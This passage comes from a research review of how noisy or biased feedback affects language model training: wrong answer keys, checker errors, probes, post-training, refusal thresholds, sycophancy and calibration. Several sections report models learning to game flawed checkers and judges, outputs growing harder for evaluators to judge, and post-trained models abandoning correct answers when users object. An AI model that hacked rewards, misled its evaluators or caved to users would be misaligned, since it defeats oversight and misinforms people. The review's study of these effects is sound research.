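How the errors fall within a group matters more. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was .891 with whole groups reversed, .864 with the results of individual attempts reversed, and .854 with individual tests reversed. GLM4 9B showed a similar pattern, although several of these settings had only one or two runs.

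Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Reversing individual verdicts mixes right and wrong answers within a group. If one of 16 attempts is correct and 10% of individual verdicts are reversed, the checker accepts on average 1.5 of the 15 wrong attempts, so the correct one shares its reward with them. Individual errors also do more harm as the model improves. By the formula of Rad and colleagues, the model learns at 62% of its error-free speed when a tenth of its answers are wrong, but at only 26% when one in a hundred is.

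Noise can also make a model less reliable without reducing the range of problems it can solve. At 40% whole-group noise, Qwen3 8B fully solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% without noise. With 16 attempts per problem, both versions solved 89.4%.

Plesner and colleagues also tried multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B scored .540 before training, .600 after training without noise and .603 after training with 30% noise. Each score comes from one run on 198 questions, so the noise could still have caused a loss of a few points.

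### When wrong answer keys do lasting damage

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach the opposite conclusion. They put the errors in the answer key instead of the verdicts. For each affected mathematics problem, the key contained a wrong answer that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself produced, and that answer stayed the same throughout training.

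Zhu and Kang started from a dataset that Shao and colleagues had used in 2025 to argue that a model can learn from entirely wrong answers almost as well as from correct ones. Of 20 sampled "wrong" answers, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the original key listed only one, and in other cases the answer-checking program failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a comparison program and manual checks to remove such cases, excluding 16.4% of the data and keeping 12,769 problems.

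The model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9.0 points below the model trained on correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 8.5 to 10 points below it on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for any response that put its final answer in a box, so it had apparently learned little beyond the expected format.

As the share of wrong answer keys rose from 10% to 100%, the average loss grew from 1.5 points to 9.8. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The steady trend supports them, but the evidence is weakest at low noise rates, because 1.5 points on MATH-500 is only seven or eight problems, and two runs on identical data could easily differ by that much.

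Youden's index shows why a wrong answer key differs from a random error. On a problem with a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer, so m is 1. It accepts only the wrong answers that match the key. If half of the model's wrong answers match, f is .5 and J is −.5. The average J over all problems may still be positive, but each time the model trains on this problem, it is pushed towards the same wrong answer.

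Using the model's own mistakes as answer keys is especially harmful because the model already tends to give those answers. Zhu and Kang found that the average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones. The model's choices also became less varied, and its solutions became shorter. It solved more problems than the untrained model on the first attempt, but fewer when both had several attempts.

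Answer keys made of random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more harm, lowering accuracy to 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. This is surprising, because almost no answer matches a random key, and a model learns nothing from a group in which no answer earns a reward. The few accidental matches may have rewarded guessing, with no correct solutions to counteract it.

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. The errors in the original examples came from ambiguous questions and misread data, so the result doesn't depend on artificial noise.

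### Why the experiments disagree

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, attributes the disagreement to the type of noise. Plesner and colleagues used new random errors each time, which partly cancel out, while Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong answers that the model was already inclined to give. This explanation fits the theory, but another study shows it is incomplete.

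Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also replaced correct keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to each problem. They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 mathematics, science or graph-puzzle problems. With up to 30% wrong keys, most models stayed close to their results with no wrong keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more of the keys were wrong.

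| Study | Error | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | New random reversals of whole groups | Under 1 point lost up to 20% noise, about 2 points at 30% |
| Plesner and colleagues | New random reversals of single attempts or tests | About 4 to 5 points lost at 10% (Qwen3 8B) |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed wrong keys from the model's own mistakes | 1.5 points lost at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
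| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed wrong keys from the model's own mistakes | Mostly close to clean at 30%, worse from 50% or more, depending on model and subject |

The findings conflict partly because the papers describe similar results differently. A loss of a few points at 30% noise is "close to clean" in one paper and a measurable penalty in another. The studies also chose their problems differently. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it always had some correct solutions to build on. This probably helps a model withstand noise, because correct methods for the cleanly labelled problems can also be useful on the others.

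Correct answers mislabelled as wrong explain the result of Shao and colleagues better than they explain the other results. Shao and colleagues reported accuracy within 5% of clean training on MATH-500 with 100% wrong answer keys, but the gap was 9 points after Zhu and Kang removed the keys that were actually correct. Rahman and colleagues also relied on automatic checks to identify wrong answers, so they could have made a similar mistake. But if 16.4% of their wrong keys were in fact right, a nominal 30% of noise would be 25%, and 70% would be 59%, so the models would still have tolerated a lot of noise. Plesner and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing known test results.

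The effect of reversed rewards depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still .4. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee success for every model and training setup.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model learned before reinforcement learning. When they trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B reached nearly its highest reward after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302, but Llama improved less on new problems. They also had a language model judge the solutions, and it more often rated Llama's reasoning as not supporting its correct answers, which suggests that Llama had memorised answers. With noisy answer keys in mathematics,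 Llama's training reward was almost the same at every noise level, so it apparently memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones.

They then tested whether earlier training could make Llama more robust. They trained the 3-billion-parameter base model on 52 billion more tokens (word pieces) of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, this model still improved clearly during reinforcement learning, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. The two model families therefore differ in noise tolerance at least partly because of their earlier training, which developers can change. They tested only one small model, so the experiment doesn't show how much preparation a larger one would need.

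### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided where the errors fell. When a checker has a weakness, the language model can influence where they fall. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of wrong answers at the start of training. J is then .99. The phrase earns a reward every time, so training makes it more common. If it eventually appears in every wrong answer, the same checker has a J of 0.

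Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat a checker's error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. They describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the share of correct first attempts ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the feature was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. In a third case, the checker accepted wrong answers with the feature only half the time, and the model did not exploit the error because correct answers received more reward.

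The damage depended on how often the model initially used the feature and how much more reward answers with the feature earned than other answers. Training can't reinforce a wrong answer that the model never produces. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The tests accepted some bad programs, but these did not become more common over 800 steps.

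Language models that act as checkers have many such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that accepted stock openings, 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Even a simple rule that rejects responses without an answer would have caught these outputs.

Plesner and colleagues saw a less obvious failure when they replaced the software tests with a language model that predicted the test results. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the trained model's true score peaked at .704 early in training and then fell to .652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the true score reached .871. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge's acceptances were less often correct. Each judge rated only the programs of the model it was training, so the comparison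 can't establish exactly which weakness caused the decline. Because the true score can fall while rewards rise, developers should track a trusted score alongside the training reward.

### Why random rewards sometimes seem to help

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, even though random rewards have a J of 0 and should teach a model nothing about correctness. Gupta and Joshi add that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

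Almost no answers earn a reward when the answer key is random, but about half do when a coin toss decides each reward. Training on such random rewards therefore constantly changes the model, though in no consistent direction.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a rule that limits how much training can change a probability in one update. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of .50 can rise to .60, but one with a probability of .01 can rise only to .012. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards mean nothing. Qwen's mathematical models often reason in a style resembling code, and Shao and colleagues argue that strengthening this tendency improved the models' answers.

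Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive an upper limit on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found little or no improvement in Llama. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so neither settles the question.

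Another explanation is contamination, meaning that a model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by M. Wu and colleagues in which models had to complete each MATH-500 problem after reading the first 60% of it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers it had already memorised. Contamination explains the weak gains on AIME 2025 well, but not the gains that Chen and colleagues found in Llama.

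The gains could also be an artefact of the evaluation. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the gains to details of the training methods and the tests, and who found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. A model that loses points for misformatted answers can gain many points by fixing the format, without getting better at mathematics. Zhu and Kang's comparison with format rewards and the 50/50 cell of Plesner and colleagues both show how large such gains can be.

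Chance can add to the effect, because the best run, or the best moment of a run, will show some improvement even if the average change is zero. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the best scores of four runs with 50% reversals had a standard deviation of .113, compared with .010 without noise.

More than one of these explanations could be true. If contamination is responsible, the gains should disappear on problems written after the model's training data was collected. If the model has only learned the format, rewarding format alone should produce the same gain. If clipping is responsible, the gains should disappear when the model is trained without it. An experiment that made all three comparisons, with several models and runs, would show how much each factor contributes.

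### Trained models that are harder to judge

A language model trained to score well with its judges may become harder for them to judge. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made human evaluators accept more wrong answers. RLHF changed the answers they were evaluating, so the evaluators did not necessarily become less capable.

The rater with d′ = 1.99 and c = 0 flags 84% of faulty answers and 16% of sound ones. If training makes faulty answers look one standard deviation sounder to her and leaves sound answers as they were, she will flag only 50% of the faulty answers. Her measured d′ will fall to .99 and her c will rise to .50, although neither her skill at spotting faults nor her threshold has changed. If sound answers also became one standard deviation more convincing, she would still flag 50% of the faulty answers but only 2% of the sound ones, and her d′ would stay at 1.99.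 She accepts the same number of faulty answers in both cases, so her false-alarm rate is needed to tell them apart. Testing her on answers from before the training would show that she hasn't changed.

Automatic judges show the same vulnerability. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge without access to the correct answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from the strongest one. That experiment compared different models and didn't train any of them against the judge. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model against a judge that reasons before it decides. The trained model's outputs also misled a separate, stronger judge, so using a new judge doesn't guarantee an independent verdict.

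If developers train the next reward model on the misled rater's judgements, her errors affect that model too. The Youden's index of her labels fell from .68 (.84 − .16) to .34 (.50 − .16) when the faulty answers became more convincing. Her feedback is therefore less informative now that the remaining faults are harder to see. Her errors also fall on the most convincing wrong answers, so collecting more of her labels won't remove them.

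## Whether training changes a language model's sensitivity or only its threshold

After bad feedback, an evaluator can measure how well a person still tells faulty answers from sound ones, but can't directly observe what she still notices. Researchers can come close to observing this in a language model. As the model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an *internal state*, for every word or part of a word. The model produces its answer from the state at the last position. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these states, with correct labels, to predict a property of the text.

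If a probe can distinguish two kinds of text but the model's answers don't, the model has information that its answers don't use. A low d′ can therefore mean that the model lacks the information, or that it has the information but doesn't use it.

### Training with correct, stereotyped and random labels

Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In most conditions he added 1,994 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a German news text. The human texts came from an Austrian newspaper, and two language models had written the AI texts on the same topics. The texts were the same in every condition, but the labels differed:

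- Correct labels gave the true author.
- Stereotyped labels treated formal writing as a sign of AI. Laubrock labelled the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts "AI", so the labels matched the truth exactly half the time.
- Random labels had no connection to the text.

Stereotyped and random labels both have a Youden's index of 0, so neither carries information about authorship, but a model can learn the stereotype. For comparison, Laubrock trained one set of models on the conversations alone and another on the same news texts with an unrelated question about their topic. He repeated each condition three times.

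The table shows the average d′ of the models' answers, which he again calculated from the AUC.

| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
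| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

After training on correct labels, the model separated the new news texts almost perfectly. It also did well on the local newspaper articles, whose AI versions came from a different language model, GPT-5.4. Practice at answering questions about the texts doesn't explain the gain, because training on the unrelated question left d′ near zero.

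Training on random labels also left d′ near zero, but the threshold varied widely between the three runs, with c between −1.10 and +2.33. At a d′ of 0.13, these values correspond to calling about 86% of texts AI in one run and about 1% in another. A likely reason is that a model trained on random labels learns to give both answers about equal probability for every text, so a small chance difference between runs can push nearly all of its answers to one side. Someone who saw only the answers might wrongly conclude that the models had learned something about authorship.

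The information remained in the models regardless of which labels they were trained on. Probes separated the chat messages with a d′ of 1.32 to 1.45 after training, compared with 1.42 in the base model. On the local newspaper articles, the probes' d′ was 2.93 to 3.14, compared with 3.14 before training. The chat messages are the better evidence, because 3.14 is the highest value the newspaper test could produce.

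The survival of the information isn't very surprising, because a classifier that used only word frequencies separated the chat messages with a d′ of 1.73. A model that still encodes which words a text contains therefore has much of the information it needs. It must also learn which words and habits of style indicate AI writing. The model learned this for news from the correct labels, but learned nothing from the random ones.

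To find where in the prompt training had its effect, Laubrock trained probes on the base model and applied them to the fine-tuned ones, and vice versa. At the positions of the text itself, this lowered d′ by at most 0.02, with one exception of 0.15. At the last position, in the upper third of the layers, d′ for the newspaper articles fell by 0.22 after training on conversations alone, 0.77 with stereotyped labels, 0.86 with random labels and 2.09 with correct ones. Random labels therefore rearranged the state from which the model answers without making it more useful.

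The stereotyped labels are an example of systematic error. A judge who relied only on Laubrock's formality score would have a d′ of about 0.74 on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts were more formal, and about −0.40 on the newspaper articles and −0.36 on the chat messages, where they were less formal. The trained model's scores of 0.32, −0.35 and −0.29 have the same signs. But only the result for textbook summaries differed reliably from the result with random labels. The formal texts also differed from the others in length, topic and the model that wrote them.

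### Why correct labels led to wrong answers about chat messages

Training with correct news labels produced a d′ of −0.58 on the chat messages, so the model rated human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. Laubrock traced this to a difference between the two kinds of text. Properties that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in the chat messages, even when no language model does the judging. A probe he trained on news in the base model separated the chat messages with a d′ of −0.44, and a word-frequency classifier trained on the same news scored −0.53.

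The fine-tuned model's answers about individual chat messages correlated with the news probe at .68, compared with .04 after training on random labels, as expected if the model had learned to follow the signs of AI news. The answers correlated less with the word-frequency classifier, at .32, and when Laubrock controlled for that classifier, the correlation with the probe was still .63. Training had made the answers follow a signal already present in the base model, even on texts where that signal was misleading.

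A judge trained on error-free labels can still mistake good for bad and bad for good in other kinds of text. Testing this judge on more news would have made it look nearly perfect. The trusted test items therefore need to cover every kind of text that the model will judge, even if the developer has already removed the noise from the training labels.

The study is only one preprint about one fairly small model, and Laubrock trained a small set of added weights, not the whole model. Other researchers can't repeat the tests on the same texts because the newspaper articles are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students who wrote the chat messages have not yet been asked for their consent.

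Most importantly for noisy feedback, he assigned the labels himself, and none of the sets was partly wrong in the way raters' labels usually are. The formula for class-dependent noise predicts that flipping a random quarter of the correct labels would leave the order of the texts intact, given enough data. By the rule for the cost of noise, 1,994 labels with a quarter flipped would carry no more information than about 500 correct ones. The study doesn't show whether that would be enough, but raising the flip rate in steps from 0 to 50% would be an easy way to test it.

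### What post-training did to six models

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by *post-training*, usually supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO or reinforcement learning. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using the same authorship question and prompt. Sensitivity (d′) fell by an average of 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. It fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version.

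The changes varied a lot. With two more versions of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three versions. Many of the models were near or below chance before post-training, so the decreases were rarely in models that had judged well. One of the clearer exceptions is Gemma 3 12B, whose d′ on textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

The yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown most of this. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which looks like a threshold problem. The graded preferences behind those answers showed that several models also ranked the texts in the wrong order.

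Some developers release a copy of the model after each training stage, so Laubrock could find out when the change happened. He also asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and found that post-training had the opposite effect on this judgement.

| Model and judgement | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, authorship of textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
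| Apertus 1.5, authorship of textbook summaries | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 2, truth of negated statements | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5, truth of negated statements | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

In all four cases, nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as the conversational version of OLMo 3, which got worse at judging chat messages only during preference training, when its d′ went from −0.09 to −0.30. These results don't show that noisy preferences are harmless, because Laubrock didn't vary the noise in any preference data, and a rater's choice of the more helpful of two replies puts little pressure on the model to change how it judges who wrote a text.

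Probes could perfectly separate true negated statements from false ones in both models, before and after training. But when Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to the negated ones, it labelled true statements false and false ones true in the base models. It had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". The base models' answers may have depended on the same signal, which would explain their mistakes with negation, although he didn't check this statement by statement.

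Some models had no room to improve. Qwen3 already judged the negated statements perfectly in its base version, and still did after further training. The base version of OLMo 3 also scored the maximum of 4.54, but its reasoning version scored only 3.80.

Laubrock suggests that the difference between the two judgements comes from the training data. He searched the fine-tuning conversations of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The conversations for Apertus showed a similar contrast. The contrast fits his training study, in which valid examples improved the answers, but it is a correlation in two datasets. Training on conversations alone also did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2 had shown after its official fine-tuning. That training used only about 2% of the official conversations and updated far fewer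 weights, so the cause of the decline remains open.

Post-training also changed how easily a prompt could move the threshold. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. The odds of "AI" rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of that answer by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models raised them by 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93, more than the information justified. The post-trained models' log-odds also varied more from text to text, so part of this increase reflects a general tendency towards extreme probabilities. An evaluator who compares thresholds before and after training should therefore keep the prompt the same.

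Post-training may change how a model reads the text as well as how it answers. Laubrock tested this by copying internal states from one version of a model into another. Halfway through the layers of Apertus, copying the base model's states for the textbook summary into the fine-tuned version changed its d′ only from −0.04 to −0.11. Copying the states for the question that followed the summary raised d′ to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43.

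In earlier layers, however, the states for the summary accounted for some of the difference between the two versions of Apertus. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model transferred up to 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated sentence, as well as how it answered the question.

### Moving the threshold and leaving sensitivity alone

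Laubrock's correct labels mainly changed the order in which the model ranked texts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tests whether training can move the threshold without changing the order. Its test, FLIPACT, contains 1,880 questions, such as whether using a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room. A rule gives each question an evidence score from −3 to 3, which measures how much closer the tool would bring the room to its normal state. The humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one, and "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above zero.

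The researchers fitted a curve to each model's share of "Yes" answers at each score. The steepness of the curve, a, measures sensitivity. The score at which the curve crosses 50%, τ, is the threshold, and a positive τ means the model is too reluctant to say "Yes".

Of the 44 models measured, 21 had a threshold that could be determined well with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 18 of those 21 were too reluctant. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. Since they are the same size, the gap probably comes from a difference in how the developer trained them.

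The researchers first tried to move the threshold by *steering*. They found a direction in a model's internal states that separated its own "Yes" answers from its "No" answers, then shifted the states along that direction while the model worked. They tested five models on When2Call, a benchmark that measures whether models call a software tool when they should. Mistral-Small's share of calls rose from 37% to 55%, and its threshold, c, fell from +0.39 to −0.13. All five models moved towards calling the tool, but the shifts in Qwen3.5-27B and phi-4 were small and failed some of the checks.

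The researchers then trained four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies, a form of *distillation*. After this training, the shift remained without steering. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct FLIPACT answers, and separately on the same answers shuffled among similar questions. The table gives results on questions the models had not trained on. The researchers could not estimate the threshold reliably after training on shuffled answers.

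| Model | Measure | Before | Distillation | Correct labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Sensitivity (a) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| | Threshold (τ) | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sensitivity (a) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| | Threshold (τ) | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 | |
| Gemma 3 12B | Sensitivity (a) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| | Threshold (τ) | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 | |
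| Mistral-Small-24B | Sensitivity (a) | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | −0.02 |
| | Threshold (τ) | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 | |

Distillation moved the threshold a long way in most of the models but produced no statistically significant change in sensitivity. The threshold shifts raised accuracy by one to five percentage points, because all four models had been too reluctant. Training on correct labels raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. It more than doubled sensitivity in Qwen3-8B and Gemma and also brought the thresholds close to zero. Better feedback can therefore improve both, so a shift in threshold doesn't rule out a change in sensitivity.

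A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. A stricter test showed that any change in sensitivity was small for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but it was inconclusive for the other two models. The researchers also chose a steering strength that kept the steered copy's sensitivity about the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sensitivity and the threshold can move separately, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on feedback moves only the threshold.

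Much of the distilled shift was a preference for the word "Yes". When the researchers reworded the questions so that "No" meant using the tool, most of the shift changed direction. But distillation transferred more than this preference. On When2Call, where no answer contains "Yes", the distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma moved further towards acting than versions trained only to say "Yes" more often. For Qwen3-8B, training only to say "Yes" more often still produced half to three quarters of the effect.

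The shuffled labels come closest to noisy feedback, and they reduced sensitivity in every model, to zero in Mistral-Small. Laubrock's random labels had no such effect because his model could barely judge authorship to begin with. When a model starts with some ability, its answers can stop showing that ability after training on uninformative labels. Herzog and Fahle's human observers, by contrast, did not fall to chance under random feedback. A person can notice that feedback contradicts what she sees, whereas the models were trained on about 1,200 questions with no way to detect that the labels were worthless. Laubrock's findings suggest that the models may still have contained the relevant knowledge, which a probe could test.

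### Refusals, sycophancy and confidence

Raters' preferences influence when an assistant refuses a request, gives in to a user or sounds confident. Some studies of these behaviours measure something like sensitivity and threshold separately. They didn't vary how many labels were wrong, so they can show which of the two changes but not how much of the change comes from noise.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied refusals by giving 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The average threshold (c) was .30 under prompts that stressed refusing and .55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models had a lower threshold under the prompts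 that stressed refusing. At a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4, a model with a c of .30 would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, while a model with a c of .55 would refuse 74% and 4%. The type of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′.

This is evidence about the effect of instructions rather than training. The 13 models differed greatly in both d′ and c, but they also differed in size, design and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of refusal training. That would require testing a model on the same requests before and after preference training, ideally with training labels of known quality. Whether training changes sensitivity or only the threshold matters because a developer could correct a threshold with a sentence in the system prompt, but would probably need new training to restore lost sensitivity.

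*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models to final releases. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the initial lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, as a difference in log probability, and how much the suggestion reduced it. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the whole lead is lost.

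Suppose a base model's correct answer leads by 1 and a suggestion reduces that lead by 1.5, so the model switches answers. After training, the lead is 6 and the suggestion reduces it by 3, so the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion had twice the effect. Yao and colleagues found that post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. Post-trained models therefore switched less often when the suggestion came with the question, even though they were no less open to influence. The lead doesn't measure sensitivity as d′ does, because a wrong answer can have as large a lead as a right one.

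The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. The base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The post-trained models gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user objected by naming another answer, the post-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, and several did so almost regardless of their confidence in their original answer.

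A biased rater could teach a model this habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a systematic bias in raters' labels that predicts when a reward model will favour agreement over correctness. In its experiments, the tilt of the reward predicted which way the language model's behaviour changed. But rater bias can't be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues found the habit in Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. DPO then weakened it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew with each stage. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends on the data and methods.

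A model's confidence can also change in two ways, by becoming too high or too low overall or by becoming worse at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The AUC, applied to right and wrong answers, measures only the second change, while calibration error mainly reflects the first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves, but this doesn't show whether the AUC changes.

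In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average AUC over seven tasks from .806 to .879, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.22 to 1.65. It also reduced calibration error from .163 to .034. GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method rewards. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs in the data. GRPO and DPO raise the probability of a favoured answer even when its advantage is slight, which makes the model overconfident. This explains a higher calibration error but not necessarily a lower AUC, because overconfidence can leave the order of the answers unchanged. The model's developers had already trained it with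 GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare on a model without that training. As in Cacioli's temperature experiment, the answers also changed, so the AUCs before and after training come from different sets of answers.

Training a model to state its confidence can improve calibration without improving sensitivity. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a model carried out tasks in a simulated environment and predicted whether its steps would succeed. Before training, its average confidence was .475, although only 5.7% of steps succeeded. Training lowered its average confidence to between .082 and .163. Calibration error fell sharply, but much of the drop came from the model learning that success was rare. It became hardly any better at telling which whole tasks would succeed.

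*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a clearer conflict between calibration and AUC. Standard reinforcement learning for stated confidence reduced calibration error, but AUC fell as training went on. This is possible because a model that gets 60% of answers right and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of .5.

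## Reducing the damage: which remedy fits which kind of noise

A remedy that suits one kind of noise can do nothing for another, or make it worse. The damage is easiest to repair when the learner still ranks answers as well as before and only its threshold for calling an answer good has moved.

### Resetting the threshold

Feedback that missed 40% of faulty answers and flagged 10% of sound ones moved one rater's criterion to .70 and cut her accuracy from 84% to 79%. Her ability to tell faulty answers from sound ones (d′) stayed at 1.99, so she doesn't need retraining. The developer tests her on 100 faulty and 100 sound answers with trusted labels. She flags about 62 of the faulty answers and 5 of the sound ones, which places her criterion near .70, give or take .25, and the developer lowers it by that amount.

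An error of .25 in the new threshold lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, because accuracy changes slowly around the best threshold. With only 50 answers of each kind, the margin of error grows to about .35 and the loss to at most about 1.5 points. A trusted set that is far too small for training is therefore large enough to correct the threshold.

Choosing the model's cut-off that gives the best results on trusted answers is less risky than correcting it with the formula for class-dependent noise, because it doesn't require assumptions about how the raters' errors arose. The formula made the learner less accurate when those errors depended on length.

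A developer can correct a model's threshold by changing a number, but a trainer has to tell a human rater how many faults she missed and how many sound answers she flagged, then test her again the next day. In both cases, d′ or the AUC on new trusted items should match its level before the noisy training. If it is lower, the rater or model has also become worse at telling good answers from bad.

### More items or more labels per item

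When errors are random, a developer with a fixed budget can label new items or collect several labels for each item. Suppose three independent raters each err on 25% of items. Their majority is wrong if two or three of them err:

3 × .25² × .75 + .25³ = .156

Taking the majority vote of three raters lowers the flip rate from 25% to about 16%, and five raters would bring it to about 10%. The third rater is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 37.5% of items. Collecting a third label only for those items gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.4 labels per item instead of 3.

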